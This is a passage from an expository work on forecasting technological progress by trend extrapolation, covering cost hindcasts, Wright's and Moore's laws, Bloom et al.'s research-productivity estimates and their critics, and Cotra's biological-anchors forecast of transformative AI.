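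Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more past years, up to m = 16, the longest window in their main comparison. If growth rates had often changed permanently, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. But at long horizons, technologies tended to improve slightly less than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish this bias from chance. Beyond that they found some evidence of it, though from far fewer technologies.

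They then used the model to forecast the price of solar modules from 2013. With 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10 and K = 0.15, they expected prices to keep falling about 10% a year. They gave about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013. The central forecast for 2030 works out at about 15 cents per watt, down from 82, and moving one standard deviation up or down multiplies or divides that price by about 2.8. They could therefore be fairly confident that solar modules would get cheaper, but much less confident about how much.

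Farmer and Lafond's transistor data cover 38 years, in which the natural log of cost changed by an average of −0.50 a year, with a standard deviation (K) of 0.24. Extending that trend for ten years gives a 148-fold fall in cost, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 47-fold to 470-fold. Cost would halve every 1.8 years at the slow end of that range and every 1.1 years at the fast end. Forecasters who quote only the central rate leave out the uncertainty found in the hindcasts.

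### Time or production

A trend over time is only one way to extrapolate. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubled. Wright's law can be written as

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

where B is a constant and w measures how quickly cost falls with experience. If w = 0.33, each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by about 20%. Researchers who compare this with an exponential fall over time usually call the latter Moore's law, even for beer.

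Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four others on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law was only slightly worse, mainly at long horizons, and the difference was borderline statistically significant. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws. A law proposed by Nordhaus, which combines time and production, fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they left it out of the final comparison.

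Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 technologies using the random-walk method. They gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming the forecaster knew future production. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly better than those from Moore's law, and when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

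The laws are hard to separate because production in these records usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r and cost falls at a steady rate |μ|, then cost follows Wright's law with exponent w = |μ|/r. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues found that cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year, doubling every 2.2 years, while cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.121 a year. The ratio of the cost rate to the production rate is 0.38, which matches the exponent they got by fitting Wright's law directly. A forecaster could therefore describe the same record as a 23% fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production or as a fall of about 11% each year.

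Fluctuations in yearly output could distinguish the laws, but adding up production over many years smooths out these fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues show that if production grows about 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points, so cumulative production grows at an almost constant rate.

Wright's law and Moore's law would give very different forecasts if production stopped growing exponentially. Suppose makers of solar modules produced the same number every year from now on. By Lafond and colleagues' figures, cumulative production would rise 4.7-fold in ten years, and Wright's law would predict a 45% fall in cost. Moore's law would still predict a 70% fall.

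Production trends sometimes break. Farmer and Lafond also extended the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. That forecast will almost certainly prove far too high, because solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of total energy use. Expert projections were not necessarily better. In a high-renewables scenario, the International Energy Agency assumed that solar modules would supply 16% of electricity in 2050, which now looks low.

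It is also unclear whether production causes costs to fall. Lower costs may instead raise production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues cite research by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially, which counts against Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues, however, expect Moore's law to do worse than Wright's law over long periods, because computing has improved faster than a constant exponential over long stretches. Their data could not settle the matter, since production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case.

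### Which technologies get into the sample

These hindcasts are the best evidence that extrapolation works without knowledge of mechanisms, so it matters which technologies they leave out. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and gas-fired power plants. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to study improving technologies. But they judged improvement from the whole record, which a forecaster at the starting date could not have seen. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then rose for ten would probably have been excluded, even though extrapolating from the first ten years would have wrongly predicted further declines.

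People rarely keep long cost records for products that failed. Testing a 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes requires 26 years of data, so someone must have kept making the product, selling it and recording its price. The memory chips that Intel abandoned because of radiation could never have been included in such a test. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, measured in a unit whose meaning stayed the same. Lafond and colleagues took most of their records from published studies of experience curves and warn that their sample is probably strongly biased.

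The sample also has limited variety. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and only four are computer or electronic hardware. Many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Because many of these chemicals are made from oil, that shock would have tested the forecasts severely.

At long horizons, a few technologies supply most of the evidence. Going by the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, only nine of the 53 technologies have records long enough for a 20-year forecast, and 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon are for American milk. Milk improved by a very regular 2% a year, so its record is weak evidence about transistors. Farmer and Lafond found that their results stayed much the same when they gave each technology equal weight or removed half of them at random,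 but neither check can correct for technologies that were never in the database.

The data often don't account for improvements in quality. They may count a television from the end of a data series the same as one from the beginning, even though the later one is much better. Farmer and Lafond argue that such errors add noise, so better data would probably make extrapolation look more accurate.

None of the three studies sorts its forecasts by whether engineers could say at the time how the next improvements would be achieved. Producers of many of the chemicals may have been improving a process they already understood, with years of known improvements still to make. The hindcasts therefore support extending a trend in a typical improving technology, but they don't show how well this works when the known method of improvement is nearing its limit.

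### Permanent changes in the trend

In the random-walk model, a shock changes the level of cost, which then resumes falling at the old average rate. A physical limit, or the loss of a major source of gains, can change the rate itself. Suppose cost has been halving every two years, with K = 0.1 and m = 20, and then starts halving every four. After ten years, the forecast is off by a factor of 5.7. That is about 4.5 standard deviations under the simple formula, so an error this large should almost never happen. A forecaster who used only the latest five years of data would notice the change sooner, but would also mistake more short-lived shocks for new trends.

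Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some of their technologies had breaks like this. They did not model the breaks, but the totals they report include the resulting errors. They think the breaks were not common or large enough to prevent useful forecasting. That is a fair reading of their sample, but for the reasons above, the sample probably contains too few breaks.

Single processors show what allowing for breaks costs. In their case, a ten-year forecast made in 2003 at the old rate of 52% a year would have been about ten times too high. Across Farmer and Lafond's technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly logarithmic rate. That relationship would give K = 0.34 for processors. With θ = 0.63, one standard deviation at ten years is then a factor of about six, so a tenfold miss is only 1.3 standard deviations and not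 very surprising. (The real processor record may have been more regular than this, which would make the miss more surprising.)

But that forecast would have allowed for a gain of 11-fold to 400-fold within one standard deviation, or a doubling time between 1.2 and 2.9 years. The range covers the slowdown only because it is so wide. This supports the weak claim fairly well, but it is much less useful to someone who needs to know whether a past rate will continue.

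Some forecasters assume that growth follows an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic, rather than a steady drift. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that such curves fit many technologies, including chips, and that some complex systems grow in several distinct phases. An S-curve can represent a permanent slowdown, but the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling, which is very hard to do from early data.

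### The aircraft-speed curve

The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine describes an early extrapolation of vehicle speeds in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961, reposted in 2011). He says that staff at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew a curve of the highest speeds people had reached, from walking and riding to trains and then aircraft. Aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903 and at twice the speed of sound by the early 1950s. The speed of each kind of vehicle rose and then levelled off, but a new kind always took over. According to Stine, the staff used the curve in 1953 to predict that a machine would reach orbital speed late in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957.

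The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* treats this prediction as a triumph of extrapolation over expert knowledge, but exaggerates when it claims that none of the technology for such journeys existed in 1953. No rocket could yet reach orbit, but German V-2 rockets had flown at more than 5,000 kilometres an hour in 1944, and rocket engineers had understood for decades how a larger rocket with several stages could go faster. The curve may have given a better date than most experts did, but it is a poor example of growth from an unforeseen mechanism. Stine also wrote his account after Sputnik had made the prediction famous, and we don't know how many other curves from that time people have forgotten.

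Stine then extended the curve himself. It bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, and he concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", or perhaps sooner. He admitted that he had no idea how, but he reasoned that the curve could continue only with a major scientific breakthrough, so one must be coming within the next twenty years, probably quite soon. This is a clear example of the strong claim, because the trend is the only evidence that a mechanism will be found. His other curves implied that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that people born after 2000 would live forever unless they had an accident.

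Stine's extrapolation would have failed even without its upward bend. Top speed doubled about every six years from the first aeroplane to Sputnik, but no crew has gone appreciably faster than that of Apollo 10, which reached about 39,900 kilometres an hour in 1969. If crewed vehicles had kept doubling their speed every six years after that, they would now travel at about 3% of the speed of light. Aircraft had fallen behind the curve even earlier, and the speed record for a jet dates from 1976. Uncrewed probes have gone much faster than Apollo 10, but mostly by falling towards the Sun, a method of little use for carrying passengers.

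Damien Broderick (1997), in an excerpt from his book *The Spike*, objects that Stine had joined four or five unrelated histories into one line. Steam locomotives and rockets share no cause that would make one follow the other on schedule. The objection applies less strongly to Kurzweil's curve from mechanical calculators to microchips, because businesses and scientists wanted cheaper arithmetic throughout that period and could switch to whichever machine supplied it. Far fewer people had a reason to pay for vehicles faster than a trip to the Moon required.

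Energy was also an obstacle to faster vehicles, because doubling a vehicle's speed takes four times as much kinetic energy, whereas making a transistor smaller reduced the energy it needed. The Technium points out that lasting exponential improvement seems to be most common in technologies that engineers can make smaller. It contrasts two trends in chip manufacturing, the size of silicon wafers and the number of components on each chip. In 1975 Moore extrapolated the growth in wafer size, to show how ridiculous such extrapolations could be, and got a wafer nearly two metres across by 2000. Wafers reached only 30 centimetres, while the number of components on each chip kept doubling.

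## Research effort and the cost of keeping a growth rate

A hindcast checks whether a product kept improving, but not how much research that took. Two products can improve at the same rate for forty years, one with a research team of constant size and the other with a team that doubles every ten years. A forecaster who has only the improvement curves can't tell the products apart, but if both companies stop adding researchers, probably only the second product will slow down.

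Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this cost for computer chips. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity is the growth rate per unit of research effort. If the growth rate stays constant while effort rises, research productivity falls.

### Counting research on chips

Bloom and colleagues assumed that the number of transistors per chip grew at a constant 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. This is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to doubling every two years. Measuring effort took more work:

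1. They collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of factory equipment from all over the world.
2. Some of these firms, such as IBM and Toshiba, also did research on many other products. For them, Bloom and colleagues used the share of patents that concerned semiconductors to estimate how much of the money went on chips.
3. They added up the spending for each year and divided it by the average income of American men with a university degree.

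The last step converts spending into the number of graduates it could have hired. If a budget triples while pay doubles, research effort has risen only 1.5-fold. Spending on laboratory equipment is counted as if it had paid for people.

By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.7% a year. Bloom and colleagues conclude that research productivity fell 18-fold, but they measured only effort and assumed a constant growth rate. If growth slowed towards the end of the period, research productivity fell more than 18-fold.

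### What happens if effort stops growing

A forecast needs a rule for how growth depends on effort. Bloom and colleagues think their evidence broadly fits this one:

g = αS·A^(−β)

- g is the growth rate of A.
- A is the level reached so far, here the number of transistors per chip.
- S is research effort.
- α is a constant that converts effort into growth.
- β measures how quickly further growth gets harder as A rises.

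If β is 0, a team of constant size can keep exponential growth going forever. If β is 1, the same team adds a fixed number of transistors each year, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

For g to stay constant, S has to grow β times as fast as A. Effort grew 6.7% a year and transistors per chip grew 35%, so β = 0.067/0.35, or about 0.19. Each doubling of transistors per chip therefore raised the effort needed for the next doubling by about 14%. Over the 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014, these increases compound to a roughly 18-fold rise in effort.

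If effort stays at its present level, every gain in A lowers g. Solving the equation then gives a doubling time of 2 × (1 + 0.067t) years after t years, so the growth rate halves in 1/0.067, or about 15, years.

| Years after effort stops growing | Doubling time | Total gain | Gain at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 14-fold | 32-fold |
| 20 | 4.7 years | 81-fold | 1,024-fold |
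| 30 | 6.0 years | about 300-fold | about 33,000-fold |

Growth never stops in this model, so the weak claim holds. The strong claim is off by a factor of about 13 after twenty years, even though growth hits no physical limit and researchers never run out of ideas.

Smaller changes in effort have milder effects. If effort kept growing at half its old pace, the doubling time would slowly lengthen towards four years, and after two decades it would still be about three. A sudden cut is worse because growth is proportional to effort, so firms that halved their research would halve the growth rate at once.

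These numbers deserve some caution because Bloom and colleagues calculated β from two average growth rates, so the model would reproduce those averages even if it were wrong. Testing it would require an industry in which research effort stopped growing for a decade or more. In the model, research also gets steadily harder, whereas Moore's 1975 breakdown of the gains showed that a major source of them can run out within a few years.

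### How much did effort really rise?

The 18-fold figure depends on which research one counts. About three-quarters of Intel's patents in 1970 concerned semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% did. When Bloom and colleagues scaled down every firm's research according to its share of semiconductor patents, the increase was 8-fold. Another method, which counted all the research of specialised chip firms but gave less weight to conglomerates and to newer firms making memory chips, put the increase at 26-fold.

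Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, set out to show how easily the result could disappear. They start from the 8-fold estimate and make three further assumptions:

1. Half of semiconductor research now concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors. This reduces the increase to 4-fold.
2. Many of the most talented people have moved to software, so the average chip researcher produces a quarter as many ideas. This removes the rest of the increase.
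3. Chip companies have become older and more bureaucratic, which makes it twice as hard to get an idea into production. Moore's law would then need half as much effort as in 1971.

Guzey and colleagues don't believe this conclusion. They find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant, and only want to show that the estimate is fragile. Bloom and colleagues asked in reply whether anyone really believes that the effective number of researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005.

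| Way of counting | Increase, 1971–2014 | β | Years for growth to halve if effort stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 0.39 | 7 |
| Broader count, less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 0.22 | 13 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 0.19 | 15 |
| Semiconductor patents only | 8-fold | 0.14 | 21 |
| Guzey and colleagues' first assumption | 4-fold | 0.09 | 31 |

The figure for Intel alone is misleading, because in 1971 Intel was a new company that did only 0.4% of the industry's research. The other rows range widely, from 13 to 31 years, but in all of them constant effort eventually fails to maintain the growth rate.

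Bloom and colleagues say that dividing by pay already accounts for differences in talent, since less able researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues answer that pay varies much less than ability. For example, Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about 1.2 times the average for male graduates. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) support this point in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, using earnings data to estimate that the average ability of researchers fell substantially as research expanded and drew in people less suited to it.

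Some of these objections matter more to a forecaster than others. A company that has to hire weaker researchers, or whose managers slow them down, still has to pay for the next doubling. But money spent on solar cells was never a cost of Moore's law, so excluding it lowers β. Ekerdt and Wu's argument also matters. If researchers' ability fell because research was expanding, it should stop falling when the expansion stops, and growth would then slow less than the simple model predicts.

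Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many people produce less than twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues allowed for this by replacing S with S^0.75, and found that growth would then take about 20 years to halve instead of 15.

### Was transistor count the right output?

Chip researchers do more than add transistors. Bloom and colleagues mention a recent shift from speed to saving energy, and the simpler number formats that Dally credits for much of Nvidia's progress don't increase the number of transistors. If part of the extra effort produced gains like these, research productivity fell by less than 18-fold. Measured by the speed of a single processor, it fell by more, because that speed nearly stopped improving while effort kept rising.

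Guzey and colleagues also object to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, which is as something that raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because the number of transistors on a chip now grows by far more each year than it did in 1971. The growth curve alone can't show which definition is right.

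Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* gives Webb's reply to this objection. If someone discovers a material that makes transistors 5% smaller, the number that fit on a chip rises by the same percentage whether the chip held a hundred before or a million, so it makes sense to measure discoveries by percentage improvement. That is reasonable for shrinking transistors, but less so for a technique that improves only one part of a chip.

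A forecast of the growth rate doesn't depend on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title for their paper. Only the growth rate and the amount of research effort matter for that question, and Guzey and colleagues accept that the definition of an idea is irrelevant to it.

Other critics think the result is unsurprising. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since 1970, and argues that there is no reason to expect the next doubling to be as easy as the first. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, makes a similar argument about research in general. The US economy grew about 2% a year in 1930. If growth were proportional to the number of researchers, the economy would now grow about 50% a year, which nobody expects. He concludes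 that steady growth from exponentially rising effort is the normal case.

When somebody at a conference told Alexander that the number of researchers can't rise exponentially forever, he answered that people who say a trend can't possibly continue have a very bad record. In 1970, a million transistors on one chip would have sounded absurd. This is the optimists' argument again, and it supports the weak claim. He may well be right, but keeping up the growth rate still takes more and more research effort, and Alexander himself thought that Moore's law was slowing down.

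Chip companies won't run out of people soon. If one worker in a thousand did chip research now, effort could grow 6.7% a year for about a century before it required every worker. AI systems that did some of the research would postpone that limit. Money is a nearer limit, because research budgets can't outgrow chip sales for long.

### Why growth was so steady

The model shows how much effort a constant growth rate requires, but not why effort rose at just the pace needed to sustain it. In Slate Star Codex's *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs*, Alexander suggests that the trend itself guided the effort. He starts from the puzzle that accounts of Moore's law list important inventions, such as printing circuits with deep-ultraviolet lasers in 1980, but none of them appears as a bend in the graph. One could use the graph to argue that the lasers made no difference, and the same argument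 would apply to every other invention on the list.

One explanation is that growth was the sum of so many small improvements that no single one is visible, which is close to Keller's view. Alexander prefers a different explanation, suggesting that physics allowed transistors to shrink at about this pace, and that the leaders of companies such as Intel noticed the pace and committed to it. The commitment then worked like a thermostat, in that firms could relax a little elsewhere when one part of the technology advanced quickly, and put more resources into any part that fell behind until it stopped being a problem.

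When people hold a quantity on target, good and bad luck affect something else instead. A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees in a cold winter, but the heating bill rises. If firms kept the transistor count on target as research got harder, their research budgets should have risen, and Bloom and colleagues found that they did.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Companies invest in the technology they expect to improve and neglect the alternatives, so that technology does improve, which seems to confirm their expectation. Competition strengthens the belief, because a chip maker that expects its rivals to offer twice as many transistors in two years has to plan for the same.

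Firms have sometimes moved resources to a part of the technology where progress was threatened. When many engineers expected optical lithography to fail by the mid-1980s, some companies paid for expensive alternatives. In 2012, with extreme ultraviolet lithography years behind schedule, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to ASML's research and to buy 23% of its shares. The three competitors funded the same supplier because none of them could stay on the trend without its machines.

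This account could supply the connecting fact that Norton's theory of induction requires for the strong claim, because firms can pursue a shared target using whatever mechanism is available.

But the target can't explain the whole record. Moore later said he didn't think anybody had planned a business around his 1975 forecast, and by then computers had already been getting cheaper quickly for three decades. Firms also didn't always slow down when they were ahead. For example, they moved faster than the 1999 roadmap. The target seems to have worked more as a minimum than as a rate firms returned to.

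Alexander worries that people could use his idea to excuse any policy that left a trend unchanged. The same danger exists for chips, since a believer in feedback can explain any invention, whether or not it changes the curve. It would be fairer to test whether research budgets rose unusually fast when engineers reported a serious obstacle, and whether the trend then recovered. The total rise in effort over 43 years fits the feedback account, but it also fits an industry whose research budget grew with its sales.

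### When firms can't stay on target

Suppose a major source of gains runs out, so the same researchers now produce half as much growth. To stay on the trend, firms have to double their research effort. In the past, their effort grew by 6.7% a year, so doubling it took about ten years. If they can't find the money and trained people sooner, the growth rate halves. In the model, it then recovers slowly if effort keeps rising, reaching about two-thirds of the old rate after ten years and four-fifths after twenty.

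Sometimes more effort can't restore the trend. Chip companies also had strong commercial reasons to meet their targets for clock speed, but leakage and heat stopped them. More money can't always speed up development either. ASML's customers made their investment in 2012 but didn't use its extreme ultraviolet machines to mass-produce processors until seven years later. Alexander allows for such failures, saying that a system of this kind would break if progress required an entirely new scientific paradigm.

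Factories are another growing expense, and the research figures mostly leave them out. According to Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. By 2015 a new one cost about $14 billion. Even so, if the number of transistors per chip doubles every two years and a factory produces as many chips as before, the factory's cost per transistor halves every four years.

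As factories become more expensive, it gets harder to find enough customers for each one. Under Rock's law, the cost of a factory doubles every four years, which is growth of 19% a year. If chip sales grew by a hypothetical 8% a year, the number of factories the market could support would halve about every seven years. Rock's law is only a rough rule, and some observers thought that costs had already stopped following it in the late 1990s. Even so, the number of companies able to make the most advanced processors fell from more than twenty in the early 2000s to only TSMC, Samsung and Intel by the early 2020s. GlobalFoundries, a former rival, gave up its 7-nanometre process in 2018 because it could not justify the expense.

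Fewer manufacturers can also weaken the feedback. The Japanese firms whose competition kept memory chips on schedule had caught up through a joint research programme, to which their government contributed about a quarter of a billion dollars. A new competitor would find it much harder to catch up today, and a company with only two rivals has less to fear from a delay. The industry has already abandoned one target, dropping its plan to move from 30-centimetre to 45-centimetre silicon wafers in the mid-2010s when nobody was willing to pay for it.

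### The same argument about whole economies

Economists disagree about whether research is getting harder everywhere. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort in the United States rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the early twenty-first century, while research productivity fell 41-fold. They also found declines in research productivity for most of the crops and diseases they studied and for most firms in a large sample. Nintil notes that a later study found the same pattern outside the United States.

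By their estimates, chips are the easiest case. For the economy as a whole, β is about 3.4, so each doubling of productivity makes further growth roughly 11 times as hard, compared with 14% harder for chips. Chip research became so much more expensive because the doublings came so quickly.

The figure for the whole economy is much less reliable because it uses total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain. Guzey and colleagues point out that US total factor productivity fell about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970. The measure evidently reflects recessions and badly run markets as well as inventions.

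Patent data suggest that ideas may not be getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms get more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that patents are still linked to growth in a firm's productivity about as strongly as before. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has declined. An essay in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. But firms may have learned to file more patents for the same ideas, so the patent evidence isn't conclusive.

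In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon argues that productivity grows by roughly constant additions rather than exponentially. Guzey and colleagues find the same linear pattern in US data since 1950. If an economy's productivity index starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, growth is 2% at first but only 1% after fifty years, when the index reaches 200. A forecaster who extended the initial 2% would have predicted 269. Bloom and colleagues reply that this strengthens their case, since it means that rapidly rising research effort produced only linear growth.

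Even a steady growth rate may come from temporary sources. In a 2002 paper, Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, attributed about 80% of the growth in US output per worker between 1950 and 1993 to more schooling and to a rising share of people working in research. Neither can rise forever, because people can't spend their whole lives at school and can't all be researchers. Jones's model predicts slower growth once both level off, even if people go on having good ideas. Chip makers face a similar limit if their research budgets have been growing faster than their sales.

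Two economic historians apply the sceptics' and optimists' arguments to inventions in general. Robert Gordon holds that growth before 1970 rested on inventions that can't be repeated, since a city can gain running water and electric light only once. Bloom and colleagues cite his view that the faster productivity growth of 1996 to 2004 was temporary. Joel Mokyr answers that our failure to imagine future inventions is not evidence that they won't come. He also thinks that because the usual statistics "were designed for a steel-and-wheat economy," they miss much of the benefit of new inventions.

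Mokyr's answer works against the part of Gordon's case that relies on elimination. Gordon goes through today's candidates, such as small robots and driverless cars, and finds them less important than the old inventions, but his list may be incomplete. His point about running water doesn't depend on a list, and it resembles Moore's point that designers can remove the empty space from a chip only once. Mokyr expects further progress because better instruments and computers let scientists discover what earlier ones could not. This makes new inventions likely, but it gives no reason to expect them to raise productivity as fast as electricity did.

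## How AI forecasts use the argument

Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to estimate how much computation developers will have and how much better their algorithms will get. Forecasters can usually say where the gains will come from over the next two or three years, but any figure for 2040 includes improvements that nobody can yet name.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary of the draft report, she first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. She then projected how much computation developers could afford each year and looked for the year when it would be enough.

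Since nobody had built such a model, Cotra compared it with the human brain in six ways, which she called biological anchors. Three of them assume a neural network that computes about as fast as a brain. These three differ in how long the model has to work before developers can tell whether a change to it has helped.

| Anchor | Central estimate of operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
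| Neural network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. For comparison, training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

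To project what developers could afford, Cotra gave each input a growth rate and a ceiling:

| Input | Rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | doubles every 2.5 years | a million-fold gain |
| Algorithms | halve the computation needed every 2 to 3 years | a 10-fold to 100,000-fold gain, depending on the anchor |
| Spending on one training run | doubles every 2 years after 2025 | 1% of the largest country's GDP |

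The result was a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

These inputs fall between the weak claim and the strong one. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that a million-fold gain in computation per dollar by 2100 is six powers of ten, half the gain of the previous 60 years. The earlier gain of twelve powers of ten means doubling every 1.5 years. Cotra assumed that growth would continue more slowly than that and eventually level off.

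She also named possible sources for part of the hardware gain. Over about 20 years, she thought, more efficient transistors could give a factor of 3 and chips designed for AI a factor of 6. If chip designs then changed less often, manufacturers could spread their research costs over more chips, charge lower prices and produce on a larger scale, each of which could give a factor of 2. Together these make 3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144. Comparing this with her growth rate shows how much of the forecast relied on sources she had not named:

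| Period | Gain in computation per dollar | Part without a named source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years at her rate | 256-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 30 years at her rate | 4,096-fold | 28-fold |
| Up to her ceiling | 1,000,000-fold | about 7,000-fold |

This is slightly unfair to Cotra, because it assumes that her named sources produce no further gains after 20 years. But it helps settle an objection by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that her model was mostly a way of restating the assumption that Moore's law would continue. The objection is largely right about her probabilities for the late twenty-first century, but much less so about those for the 2030s.

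Cotra made a version of the optimists' argument. She thought her model gave too low a probability for distant dates, because by then researchers would probably have found routes to transformative AI other than scaling up 2020 methods. She also thought it gave too high a probability for near dates, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays. Most forecasters who appeal to unknown inventions don't make the second adjustment.

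### How the inputs fared

Effective compute grew much faster than forecast. Cotra had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, as had Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model extended Cotra's work to include AI systems that speed up AI research. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which uses figures John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at the forecast rate and about 140,000-fold at the actual rate.

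The forecasters were close on spending and on the price of computation. Most of their error came from algorithms, which they had expected to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI put the rate at about 200%, a threefold improvement each year. Physical computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year, as fast as the forecasters had expected hardware and algorithms to grow combined.

Cotra based her rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study, which found a doubling time of 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, but not on a transformative model that didn't exist yet. According to Astral Codex Ten, the study underestimated the rate for frontier AI because AlexNet's score was an easy target. The threefold figure is only one of several estimates covered in the chapter on algorithms, but even the lowest, 1.57-fold a year, is above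 Cotra's rate.

She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that her long-run hardware forecast was poorly informed. Marius Hobbhahn pointed out another weakness, that she had entered the rates as fixed numbers. Giving each rate a range would have shown how much the model's dates depended on algorithms, and would have raised the probability of early dates.

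In 2022 Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median to 2040. One of her reasons was that AI might transform the world once it could do most AI research, which is easier than doing every kind of science. She had also found that her starting figure for computation per dollar was nearly ten times too low. Her growth rate was roughly right, but at a doubling time of 2.5 years, the error in the starting figure equaled eight years of progress.

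Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ operations to the 3 × 10³⁴ in Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but only 11 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's method from the start. He thought her dates were too late because either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find a better approach before the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, this reasoning has held up, although the faster progress came from scaling up deep learning, not a new approach. Yudkowsky didn't need to know which route would work, which is a strength of the weak claim. But his argument gives no rate, so it gives no basis for choosing between 2030 and 2045.

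### A thousandfold gain by 2030

Some forecasters rely on unknown mechanisms much more heavily than Cotra did. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* compares two ways of extending the record over the seven years to 2030. Computation becomes about 10 times cheaper if growth is exponential, and about 1,000 times cheaper if the growth rate itself rises, as in Kurzweil's curve. The writer did not know how anyone could achieve the larger gain, but argued that "responsible forecasting" must allow for unforeseeable paradigm shifts.

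It is reasonable to allow for advances that no one can yet describe, but that doesn't settle how probable they are. The thousandfold gain requires price-performance to double every 0.7 years. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the price-performance of AI chips doubled only every 1.7 years, according to the Epoch AI estimate in the first chapter. After three years at that rate, it would have to grow about 290-fold in the remaining four years, doubling every six months. New chips take years to design and manufacture, so any mechanism that could achieve this by 2030 should already be visible.

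### Extending METR's time horizon

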